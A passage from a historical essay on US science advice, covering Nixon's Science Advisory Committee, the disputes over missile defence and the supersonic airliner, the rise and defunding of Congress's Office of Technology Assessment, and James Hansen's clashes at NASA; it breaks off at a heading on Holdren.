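Officials also misreported the advice they had received. David Packard, Laird's deputy, had led the review that produced Safeguard. When Fulbright asked which scientists outside the Pentagon he had consulted, Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later Panofsky told the subcommittee that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the deployment was unwise. Packard later sent a list of scientists whom Foster had consulted, which included PSAC's members. Further questions from Fulbright revealed that Foster had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced the decision.

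The Senate approved the first two Safeguard sites in 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. In 1970 the administration asked for more sites. Foster told the senators that he had put together a group of scientists, including opponents of Safeguard, and that its report said the equipment would do what the Defense Department wanted. Two members of the group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore to deny that they had endorsed the plan, and then testified against it. In the report, which the Pentagon released that July, the group concluded that a more cost-effective defence of the missile bases was possible, and did not agree on whether Safeguard would work against China.

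### The supersonic airliner

Kennedy had committed the government in 1963 to a supersonic airliner that would compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the design grew. Primack and von Hippel are physicists who wanted advisers to speak out more often, and they openly criticize the project's supporters. Kennedy's proposal called for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds. It limited the sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, to 1.5 pounds per square foot in cruising flight and 2 during acceleration, and it compared a boom of 2.5 to thunder or an explosion at close range. By the late 1960s the design weighed 750,000 pounds, and engineers expected a boom of 2 in cruising flight and 3.5 during acceleration.

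When Nixon took office, he commissioned two reviews of the supersonic transport. Officials from several departments, including his science adviser, DuBridge, carried out one. Their panels doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets, and expected a very high percentage of the people affected to find its boom and airport noise intolerable. Garwin, who had just begun his second term on PSAC, led the other with a panel of outside technical experts, which recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon had both reports by the spring. On September 23, 1969, he decided to continue the program anyway, so that the United States would keep its lead in air transport.

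The White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin got the officials' papers released that autumn, but the Garwin report stayed secret until after Congress had ended the programme. Garwin's panel had recommended cancelling the programme, but in April 1970 DuBridge wrote that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the panel's report was "highly critical" of it.

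DuBridge had also changed his position. In March 1969 he advised against subsidising an airliner that had neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance, but a year later he said that he now shared the President's faith that industry would solve the problems. He told one congressman that he was a soldier and would support the President's decision. Edward David, who replaced him in September 1970, also withheld the report and campaigned for the airliner more actively than DuBridge had.

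Several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. He told them that each time Boeing failed to meet a requirement, the Federal Aviation Administration had issued an easier one. He also calculated that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at the airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited some of the project's supporters in Congress.

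Garwin explained his rule for what he could say in an August 1970 magazine interview, quoted in *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025). He was not a full-time member of the administration, and he felt himself "in the same position as a lawyer who has many clients". He could advise both Congress and the President, as long as he did not use information from one in dealing with the other. He thought he should advise both because very few people knew these programmes well. He was also careful to say that he spoke only for himself.

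The rule allowed Garwin to discuss the aircraft but not his report. The distinction made little difference in practice, since anyone who heard him testify could guess what his panel had concluded. The comparison with a lawyer is also imperfect, because a lawyer cannot normally argue against one client on behalf of another in the same dispute, and the White House had some reason to see the hearings as such a dispute. Wiesner told Langer that Garwin's testimony had drawn criticism because it opposed the administration's position.

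Support in Congress fell quickly. In 1970, the House passed funding for the supersonic transport project by 176 votes to 172, and the Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41. In March 1971, both chambers voted to end the project (Bugos, 1976, *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*). The government had spent nearly $1 billion on it.

### The adviser's dilemma

An adviser who finds that officials are misleading the public about the technical facts can keep quiet and stay useful inside the government, or speak out and probably lose access. Primack and von Hippel's *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974), a chapter in the same book as their airliner study, sets out the arguments for each choice.

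The practical case for confidentiality is fairly strong. Few advisers will press an unwelcome view on powerful officials, and if one such adviser leaves, the replacement may be a "yes man". The damage to many later decisions could then outweigh the benefit of correcting one falsehood, especially since speaking out may achieve nothing.

Advisers also gave reasons of principle. Some compared their duty to the one a lawyer owes a client. Others said that an adviser's duty ends once the President is well informed, because the President, whom the whole country elects, is responsible for policy. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for analysts, published guidelines in which it told members to report only to a study's sponsor, unless the sponsor authorised them to report to others.

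Primack and von Hippel thought the arguments from principle were absurd. They replied that comparing advisers to lawyers treats Congress and the public as the President's opponents and gives one side nearly all the lawyers. They also argued that advisers remain citizens and that their special knowledge increases their duty to defend the public interest.

Their answer to the practical argument was that people usually overestimate their future influence. An adviser in the middle of a dispute has learned how hard it is to change anything and expects speaking out to achieve little, but still has high hopes of influencing the next dispute. Staying silent to preserve influence therefore seems better every time, and the adviser may keep doing it until nobody wants the advice. Silence can also reduce the adviser's influence, because officials have less to fear from an uninformed Congress and public.

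Primack and von Hippel saw the Vietnam War as an example of the harm loyalty could do. In the summer of 1966 a secret study for JASON concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not working. McNamara used its findings to oppose heavier bombing, but Johnson rejected his argument. The scientists had also proposed an electronic barrier to cut the flow of supplies, as a less destructive alternative to bombing. The military built part of the barrier and kept bombing. One leader of the study told Primack and von Hippel that he had been "a dupe", and he resigned from all his government advisory posts.

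Scientists who speak out risk more than their access, since they may be opposing an agency that pays for research at their own laboratories. Primack and von Hippel also warned that signing a petition or making one statement usually does little except antagonise officials. An adviser who wants to change a policy may have to campaign for years, and committee service is poor training for that.

They proposed that advisers should alert the public when government policies may threaten public health and welfare, and when officials damage public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. If the danger is uncertain, they argued, the public should have a chance to judge whether the benefits are worth the risk.

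These guidelines leave a lot to the adviser's judgment, since most decisions about weapons or chemicals "may" threaten somebody's welfare. Primack and von Hippel wrote that they knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded concern. This is only weakly reassuring, because they had found very few advisers who went public.

Wiesner instead thought that full-time officials who wanted to fight a policy should resign first, but that part-time advisers should be free to speak. This seems more workable, because a professor who spends two days a month in Washington does not speak for the President. But neither Wiesner's rule nor the two guidelines deal with the danger to colleagues, which is that the President could close the whole committee. Primack and von Hippel wrote mainly about what an individual adviser might lose.

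Garwin kept his access at first. In August 1971 he and Drell, who had both testified against the administration the year before, secretly briefed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. They recommended a spy satellite that would send its pictures by radio instead of dropping film to earth. Kissinger approved it the next month and cancelled a rival design. Garwin remained on PSAC until 1972.

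### How the White House closed its science office

Nixon won re-election by a wide margin in November 1972. Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), dates PSAC's last meeting to that autumn. The members had planned to discuss how to improve their relations with the President, but Stever arrived late and found them leaving. The physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired."

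Other accounts date the abolition slightly later: Holdren and colleagues to just after Nixon's second inauguration in January 1973, and Garwin to February. The members may have heard about it before the public did, or Stever, writing about thirty years later, may have misremembered the date of the meeting.

David resigned as science adviser on January 3. On January 12 George Shultz, who was both treasury secretary and an assistant to the President, told Stever that the White House would abolish the Office of Science and Technology, which had supported PSAC's work. Many of its duties would go to the NSF. Over lunch the next day, Stever told Shultz and Roy Ash, the new budget director, that the government still needed something like PSAC. They replied that this would not happen.

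Nixon sent *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1973) to Congress on January 26. Under the law of the time, such a plan took effect unless the House or the Senate rejected it within 60 days. The plan abolished the Office of Science and Technology and gave all its legal functions to the NSF's director, but it did not mention PSAC. Nixon needed a plan to abolish the office because an earlier reorganisation plan had created it. He could close PSAC on his own authority, so a vote in Congress against the plan would not have saved the committee.

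Congress showed little interest in saving the office either. A catalogue entry for the House Government Operations Committee's *Reorganization plan no. 1 of 1973* (1973) records a subcommittee hearing on February 26. Neither chamber rejected the plan. Stever was nearly shocked by how little members said about it. One congressman told him he supposed the President could organise his White House as he liked. The plan took effect on July 1.

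The change moved science advice further from the President. William Baker, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and chairman of a group of scientists and engineers who supported Nixon, explained the new arrangements at a press conference on January 29. The NSF's director would report to the President through Shultz, and the budget office would take over the old office's work on research budgets. AIP's March 1973 news report *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* quotes a former PSAC member who thought this might work better. Shultz was responsible for the economy and had real power over civilian research, so a good relationship with him could be worth more than a weak one with the President.

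In his message to Congress, reprinted in the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), Nixon said that presidents would continue to rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology. PSAC had been most useful as a check on that department's proposals.

After scientists complained, the administration appointed Stever as science adviser on July 10, while he remained NSF director, and promised him a direct line to the President and a role in classified work. He set up a Science and Technology Policy Office inside the NSF but struggled to recruit staff from the old White House office, because many were bitter and others thought the move a step down. Science advice continued in this weaker form until Congress created a new White House science office in 1976.

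### Why Nixon abolished PSAC

Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, argues that Nixon dismantled the whole advisory system because a handful of advisers had opposed his policies publicly and persuasively. The Federation of American Scientists gave a similar explanation in 1973, when it blamed the abolition on PSAC's willingness to call "the shots as they see them". Probably the best evidence for this explanation is Stever's recollection that the committee's very name was anathema to the White House. Garwin says only that his own airliner report "may have contributed" to the abolition.

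The timing does not show whether the abolition was revenge. It came almost two years after Nixon lost the airliner vote, a long delay for an act of revenge. But he may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with scientists before the 1972 election, and Garwin had testified against his views again that year.

Hostility had been building for years, so Stever calls it "simplistic" to blame the missile defence dispute alone. Wiesner traced some of the hostility to Johnson's time as vice president, when PSAC's scientists opposed the crewed space programme and Wiesner opposed the fast airliner that Johnson wanted. Vietnam made relations much worse. Nixon then let it be known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgments about missile defence. Stever thought that by 1973 the science adviser's direct access to the President had been of little value for several years.

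PSAC had declined, but the White House was still using it in 1972. That year the committee considered whether the country should end compulsory smallpox vaccination, just before the question went to Nixon. Garwin was the only one of the 18 members who opposed ending it. The decline helps to explain why so few people in government defended PSAC, but it does not by itself explain why Nixon abolished the committee instead of ignoring it.

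Nixon's official reason was to have a smaller White House. On January 5 he had announced plans to cut the president's staff and move work to the departments. The same reorganisation plan also abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness, the Civil Defense Advisory Council and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, none of which had led the opposition to Safeguard or the airliner. Baker added that the science office had been so successful that the agencies could now coordinate their own research.

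The agencies' improvement at research may be a fair reason to close a staff office, but it is a poor reason to close PSAC, because the agencies still have an interest in their own projects. Nixon expected to save only a little over $2 million a year by closing the science office and the space council together.

The wish for a smaller White House probably explains why the closures came in early 1973, but not why Shultz and Ash ruled out any replacement for a part-time committee or why Stever could not use its name. Resentment of the scientists' dissent explains both much better. Dissent was probably a major cause of PSAC's end but not the only one, and it might not have been enough if Nixon had still depended on the committee.

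PSAC had survived changes of party in 1961 and 1969, even though several of its former members were about to testify against missile defence at the time of the second change. The danger came from President Nixon, who had lost trust in the committee and could close it without anyone else's approval. His re-election did not reduce that danger.

### What the dissent achieved

The airliner never flew, and no later president revived it. Garwin deserves some of the credit because he testified publicly. Nixon had rejected his confidential report, and Congress could not read it. Primack and von Hippel thought Congress withdrew its support mainly because it wanted the money for other priorities. They thought expert testimony that the aircraft was premature and barely economic then settled the matter.

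Citizens' groups did at least as much as the advisers to defeat the airliner. William Shurcliff, a physicist who had never advised the government on it, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 with the biologist John Edsall. He ran it from home, for four or five hours on most weekday evenings. The league grew to about 4,000 members, and his handbook on the subject sold more than 100,000 copies. Another group persuaded fifteen well-known economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the project. Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the sonic boom was the key to the opposition's victory. This seems plausible, because the noise gave millions of people a personal reason to care about a technical dispute.

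The scientists did not stop missile defence. Wiesner was sorry to have lost, but he told Langer that the opposition had held spending on the system to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. He also thought Congress had learned to question weapons programmes seriously. Kistiakowsky agreed, and pointed out that PSAC had fought similar battles under Eisenhower entirely in secret.

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It prohibited nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 agreement reduced this to one site. The United States completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976.

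The treaty rested on an argument that the science advisers had put to Johnson in 1967, that defences would drive both sides to build more offensive missiles. The advisers plausibly helped bring about the treaty, but this has not been shown. Their testimony contributed to the close Senate vote of 1969 and probably made a large American system less likely. But supporters of Safeguard could reply that the Soviet Union agreed to limits because the United States had begun to build defences, and Killian and Hornig had themselves accepted in 1967 that a thin system might help in negotiations. Both pressures may have mattered, and there is no clear evidence that Nixon relied on the dissenters' advice.

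The treaty remained in force under six presidents after Nixon. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States withdrew in June 2002 without a vote in Congress.

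## How control of the budget closed Congress's technology office

Nixon had closed PSAC on his own authority. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress, was established by law and survived a bitter dispute with President Reagan over missile defence. It closed in 1995 because a new majority in Congress stopped funding it.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

By the early 1960s Congress was approving large sums for space, weapons and research, mostly on the advice of the agencies that would spend the money. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the same scientists who had thought up a programme. Jerome Wiesner, then Kennedy's science adviser, told a House subcommittee much the same. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly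 because it wanted advice independent of the executive.

The subcommittee's chairman, Emilio Daddario of Connecticut, also worried about technology's side effects, especially on the environment, and from 1967 he proposed an office that would warn Congress of them early. Critics called the idea "technology harassment", and one economist told the subcommittee that nobody could work out the full effects of even past technologies. Daddario and his allies increasingly replied that the office would only inform Congress and not regulate anything. The disputes over missile defence and the supersonic airliner helped their case because officials in both had kept their own scientists' doubts from Congress.

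When the House debated the bill in February 1972, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Jack Brooks of Texas thought the bill would make this worse, because only four of the eleven members of the office's board would come from Congress and he expected the president to control the other seven. The House gave those seven seats to legislators and passed the bill 256 to 118, with Republicans almost evenly divided. One opponent, H.R. Gross of Iowa, asked why Congress's existing audit agency could not do the work. Nixon signed the law on October 13, 1972, about three months before the end of PSAC.

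### A board that neither party could control

The final law gave OTA a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party in each chamber. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director early. Only the board, the director in consultation with the board, or a committee chair could start a study.

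OTA also had an advisory council, made up of ten outside members and the heads of two other congressional agencies, but it had little influence. The board approved OTA's first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for the council to meet. Harold Brown, one of the former Pentagon research chiefs who had met Johnson in 1967, resigned as the council's chairman in 1975.

Although OTA's board was evenly split between the parties, politics still affected the office at first. Several board members placed their own aides on its staff. Daddario, OTA's first director, resigned abruptly in May 1977. Newspapers reported that the board's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had forced him out to make room for a Kennedy aide. Both men denied it, but a Republican left the board, complaining of a "one-man operation".

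Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, ended the hiring of members' aides, even though a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget if he did. According to *Science and Congress*, a history of the agency in The New Atlantis, Peterson answered that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation.

Peterson was less successful when he tried to choose the subjects OTA studied. His staff drew up a list of long-term priorities with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Committee chairs on the board saw the list as competition for their own requests, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah objected strongly to a proposed study of population growth that mentioned contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979. OTA kept its independent staff, but Congress continued to set most of its agenda.

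The next director, the physicist John Gibbons, stayed for 14 years. Under him, OTA set out policy options and their likely consequences but left the choice to Congress. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA had made recommendations in its first assessment and soon realized this was probably a mistake.

### From request to report

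Graves and Schuman (2020) report in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that an assessment took 18 months on average. OTA's 1993 study of drug companies' research costs is a good example of what the process was meant to achieve. Congressional committees had worried about drug prices for more than 30 years, and both the industry and its critics had many experts of their own.

A study normally began with a letter from a committee chair. OTA also required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and it usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject. The board then voted on whether to go ahead. If it approved, a small team of OTA staff led the study, typically with a budget of about half a million dollars.

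The team recruited an advisory panel from the opposing sides. The panel for the drug study included economists, activists and company officials, both liberal and conservative. The team reviewed existing research, held workshops and paid contractors for specific analyses. In OTA's early years, contractors wrote many of the reports, but committee staff found these too technical, so OTA's own staff took over most of the writing. Outside experts reviewed the drafts.

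OTA's drug study reported that the government's health laboratories had no means of protecting the public's investment in new drugs. It did not decide whether the companies were profiteers, as critics claimed, or were earning a fair return on risky research. Both sides in the price debate could use the report, which was roughly what OTA wanted.

Because its readers were busy, the team then prepared a short summary and a single page for members of Congress, and briefed the committees in person. One representative reportedly asked whether the single page could be double-spaced. Committee staff read the full reports much more often than members did and could call OTA's analysts for help long after publication.

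OTA produced nearly 750 publications, counting background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985; figures of about 200 seem to include contractors and temporary workers. In some years 1,500 or more outsiders took part in its studies.

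### Reports that affected legislation

OTA's clearest effect on a law came from its 1983 study of the polygraph, or lie detector. A congressional committee had asked whether the tests worked, and OTA reviewed the published research without doing experiments of its own. It found that in criminal investigations the polygraph detected lies better than chance, but with error rates that could be considerable. It also found that there was no scientific basis for using the polygraph to screen staff for security. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of the tests, and The New Atlantis attributes the law in no small part to OTA's findings. The law exempted government employers, so Congress did not apply the finding on security screening to the government's own staff. The law is still in force in 2026 and is probably OTA's best claim to having shaped a lasting policy.

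In a 1994 study, OTA reviewed the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers over five years. OTA judged the equipment sound but found that the agency had not thought enough about how it would improve its service. Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars, probably more than OTA cost in its last ten years.

OTA's part in the Clean Air Act debates of the late 1980s is harder to measure. After its assessment came out, committee staff from both parties asked its analysts to calculate how particular provisions would affect particular states. Blair also credits OTA with showing Congress that competition among electricity companies was technically possible if the government introduced it carefully. He ran OTA's energy programme, so he knew its work well but also had a reason to judge it favourably.

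Most of the reports had no effect that anyone could trace so directly. Some led Congress to drop a bill, an effect that is easy to miss. Many others were on subjects of passing interest, and few people remember them.

### The quarrel over missile defence

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became secretary of defence. Carter considered whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot missiles down. He concluded that the chance of the shield working as promised was so small that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy".

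That sounds much like a recommendation, and Carter had written the paper without the usual advisory panel. The Pentagon objected strongly, and the administration accused OTA of revealing defence secrets, a charge Kunkle says did not hold up. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit Reagan's plan. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to check Carter's work. They commended it, and Gibbons did not withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three analysts were unsympathetic to missile defence.

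OTA followed with a fuller and more balanced assessment in 1985, which still gave supporters little hope. It issued a third report in 1988, about 900 pages long in its classified version, and concluded that the system could stop at best "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles. Democrats used the report to argue for cutting the programme. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

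PSAC had lost its place after a very similar dispute, but OTA kept its place because Reagan could not dismiss its staff or cut off its money, and Congress did not do so for him. OTA continued to grow while Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, so it had already survived a political shift in one of the two chambers that funded it.

### Neutrality as a way to survive

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that whether experts who work close to politicians become partisan depends on how many politicians they have to please. An adviser who serves one president may gain from loyalty. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) depended on both parties, both chambers and dozens of committees. Taking sides could turn any of them against it, so neutrality was a strategy for survival as much as a professional ideal.

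OTA's history fits Bimber's theory fairly well. Its reputation for partisanship was worst in the 1970s, when a few board members had their own people on the staff, and best under Gibbons, when it worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. Presidential advisers fit the theory less consistently. Lee DuBridge came around to Nixon's view of the supersonic airliner, as the theory predicts. Richard Garwin testified against the airliner, which the theory does not predict, although he was only a part-time adviser and had a career elsewhere.

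By 1991 OTA's strategy seemed to have worked. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one closer to the Democrats, which found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The think tanks attributed this largely to OTA's efforts to avoid firm positions on policy.

### The vote that saved OTA and the votes that closed it

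A few conservatives tried to end OTA's funding in 1993 but failed. The elections of November 1994 then gave Republicans control of both chambers, and of the House for the first time in 40 years. In their campaign platform, the Contract with America, House Republicans had promised to reduce the number of committees and cut committee staff by a third. According to Graves and Schuman, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, also wanted to close a whole agency so that Republicans would have the moral authority to demand deeper cuts from the executive branch.

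By March 1995 Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee on Congress's own budget, had said he would end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget, and ending OTA's funding would provide about a tenth of that cut. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, quoted a magazine's description of OTA as "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it.

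In the House, Ron Packard of California and his subcommittee left OTA out of the spending bill for 1996. When the bill reached the floor on June 21, Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, moved to put OTA back. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's board, then proposed a compromise that would cut about 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and a third of its money, and move it into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress.

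The House accepted Houghton's change by 228 votes to 201, but then voted 214 to 213 against adding the changed amendment to the bill. Democrats protested that the Republican leaders had ignored two Democratic members who were trying to vote. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reported that some Republicans who had supported Houghton were angry too, and the leaders agreed to hold the vote again.

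Before the new vote on June 22, Packard told members that the Speaker strongly opposed the plan and warned that it would take $16.5 million from the Library, leaving it unable to catalogue a quarter of its new holdings. The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, also opposed the plan. The House approved it anyway, by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). The Congressional Research Service states in its history of OTA that the transfer did not pass. The House did pass it, but the final law did not include it.

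On July 18 the Senate's appropriations committee voted to close OTA and rejected the merger, on the grounds that the merger would substantially harm the Congressional Research Service. Two days later Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed giving OTA $15 million and eventually combining it with two other congressional agencies. His co-sponsors included Orrin Hatch, whose attacks had helped drive out Peterson in 1979 but who now wanted to keep OTA. The Senate rejected the proposal 54 to 45.

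A conference committee of both chambers had to settle the difference, and on July 27 it chose to close OTA. According to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from COSSA's newsletter for social scientists, the members accepted the view of Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, that OTA was "a luxury". Each chamber could then only accept or reject the whole bill, worth about $2.2 billion, and few members would reject it to save one small agency. The bill was also a poor subject for a presidential veto because it concerned how Congress ran its own business, as AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) had predicted.

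OTA's opponents would have needed a majority in both chambers to repeal its founding law. But its defenders also needed a majority in both chambers to renew its funding each year, so the Senate's refusal was enough to close the office, even without the House's agreement.

The office closed on September 29, 1995. Its staff hurried to finish 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so, according to Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*. They ran out of time for several large studies, including one on protection against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The spending law, which provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure, took effect only on November 19. The National Academies, the private body that advises the government on science, later hired about fifty of the office's former staff.

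### Saving money, duplication, delay and bias

Closing OTA saved very little money, since the office cost less than 1% of Congress's budget. Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit. The House could have paid for OTA in full and still met its target. Republican leaders also refused Houghton's plan, which would have saved about $7 million and kept most of OTA's work going.

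The closure makes more sense as a symbol of thrift. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber 1998) argues that Congress wanted to look careful with money but could not cut programmes with powerful supporters, so it picked an agency that had a tiny budget and that the public barely knew. A Heritage Foundation witness came close to saying this at a hearing in April 1995, when he told appropriators that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that they should abolish it. Much of the press treated the closure as short-sighted or as the loss of a congressional perk, so Republicans did not get the good publicity they may have hoped for.

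Packard mainly argued that OTA was redundant because the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (Congress's audit agency) and the National Academies could do the same work. There was some overlap, since the auditors had found problems with the Social Security computers before OTA studied them. But the research service mainly answered quick questions. One of its employees, who had also worked at OTA, recalled that anything taking two weeks used to count as a "major project". The auditors mostly reviewed what agencies had done. The Senate committee further weakened Packard's argument when it refused the merger because OTA and the research service worked so differently.

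Some evidence from after the closure also suggests that OTA was not superfluous. Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* summarises research which found that the committees that had relied on OTA have since heard from fewer experts from research organisations, though other changes in Congress may explain part of this.

The complaint that OTA was slow had more merit. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said its reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted this sometimes happened but said his staff gave committees interim reports and testimony when asked. Other defenders argued that OTA mostly worked on slow-moving problems that Congress would revisit for years. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps a member who needs an answer before a vote next month.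 Still, delay was a poor reason to send the work to the National Academies, which often took longer.

Gingrich later called OTA an unnecessary middleman and said that members could simply talk to scientists. Blair answered that someone buying a house wants an independent inspector. Members could hear from plenty of scientists but had few ways to tell which ones to believe.

The role of suspected bias is the hardest to judge, because Republicans seldom cited it in public. The New Atlantis reports that many of their leaders privately thought OTA too liberal and still resented its work on missile defence. Blair, who was there, doubts that this was the main cause. Just after Congress removed OTA from its budget, Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at the office, wrote that it had been small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to cut. Three decades later he told the Center for Study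 of Responsive Law (2026) that OTA's highly visible work on missile defence was part of the trouble.

The Republicans most familiar with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) defended it. All the members of its board spoke up for it in 1995, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Their support is some evidence that OTA was not seriously biased, though most of them had asked to join the board and probably already favoured the agency. Resentment of the missile defence reports probably made the leadership less willing to compromise. But those reports were at least seven years old by then, and the search for a symbolic cut explains the timing of the closure much better.

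### Praise without defenders

Bimber's theory explains how OTA earned the respect of both parties, but that respect did not save it. Gibbons, Clinton's science adviser by 1995, said of the problem, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Cato Unbound goes further and suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. This seems doubtful, because the Democrats, the party most likely to support it, had just lost both chambers, and OTA had nearly been ruined in the 1970s when it seemed to belong to Kennedy.

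Other neutral offices survived. On June 22, right after the vote on OTA, the House debated whether to give an extra $1.1 million to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. A law passed earlier that year required new estimates of the costs Congress was imposing on the states, and members needed the budget office to produce them. Fazio thought the office needed at least $2.5 million, and he opposed the proposal only because the money would come from a folklife centre.

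The Congressional Budget Office was no more partisan than OTA, but Congress could not follow its own rules without it, while bills could proceed without a technology assessment. The Congressional Research Service was protected in a different way, because it answered questions from every member's office. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, all of whom were replaced in January 1995, and most of the many new members had barely heard of OTA.

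With 143 permanent staff and studies that took 18 months, OTA would have been overwhelmed by requests from all 535 members of Congress, which is one reason the law limited who could request studies. That limit also left OTA with few supporters outside the committees. More short papers for ordinary members might have helped, and Blair thinks a new OTA would need to provide them. But a formal role in passing laws, like the Congressional Budget Office's, would probably have protected OTA better.

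### The law that Congress never repealed

Congress stopped funding OTA but did not repeal its founding law. The law still provides for a director, a board of twelve legislators and an advisory council, all now vacant, and still lists who may request a study. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House did not formally appoint its board members even in 1995, and neither chamber has appointed any since that Congress ended.

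Because OTA's founding law is still in force, the office would be unusually easy to revive legally. Congress would only have to fund it and appoint a board, and members have tried several times to do so. But the law would protect a new OTA no better than it protected the first. It sets the balance between the parties and the length of the director's term, but it does not guarantee funding from one year to the next.

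## How legal duties protected climate scientists' work, and where they failed

Congress closed OTA by defunding it, without repealing the law that created it. The work of some federal climate scientists has had better legal protection, because Congress required agencies to publish a particular report or to act on a particular kind of finding. Presidents who disliked the results had trouble stopping that work, but they could often replace the people who did it. A scientist's risk of being replaced depended largely on the kind of post they held.

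### Hansen's three decades at NASA

The physicist James Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a climate laboratory in New York, from 1981 to 2013. He was a career civil servant and kept his job under five presidents.

On June 23, 1988, Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. PSAC had warned Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, but Hansen got far more attention, partly because the country was in a drought and a heatwave. In 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which set up a national programme of climate research. Hansen's testimony probably helped, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) traces the programme to planning that agencies had begun under Reagan, so it is hard to say how far Congress relied on him.

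Hansen's job security did not give him control over his own testimony. Before he testified again in May 1989, the White House budget office inserted a passage that played down his conclusions. Hansen warned Al Gore, the senator running the hearing, and then told the senators that the passage did not reflect his views. This embarrassed the White House, and Hansen stayed in his post.

A longer dispute began in December 2005, after James Hansen called in a lecture for prompt emissions cuts. NASA's press office told him it would review his lectures, papers and interview requests in advance. George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee in the office, refused National Public Radio's request to interview Hansen. Hansen took the story to the New York Times, which published it on January 29, 2006. Within days, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told staff that press officers should not alter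 scientific material. Deutsch resigned after it emerged that he had not finished the degree he claimed, and in March NASA adopted a policy that let its scientists speak to reporters about their work.

NASA's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the press office had played down and misrepresented climate science from late 2004 to early 2006, so Hansen was not the only one affected. He was hard to dismiss and well known enough to get his complaint onto a front page. A junior colleague would have had much the same legal protection but probably could not have forced NASA to change its policy.

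Hansen left by choice in 2013 to campaign on climate change. His laboratory had less protection than he did. In 2025 the administration ended the lease on its New York offices and told the staff to work from home.

### Holdren's eight years at the White House

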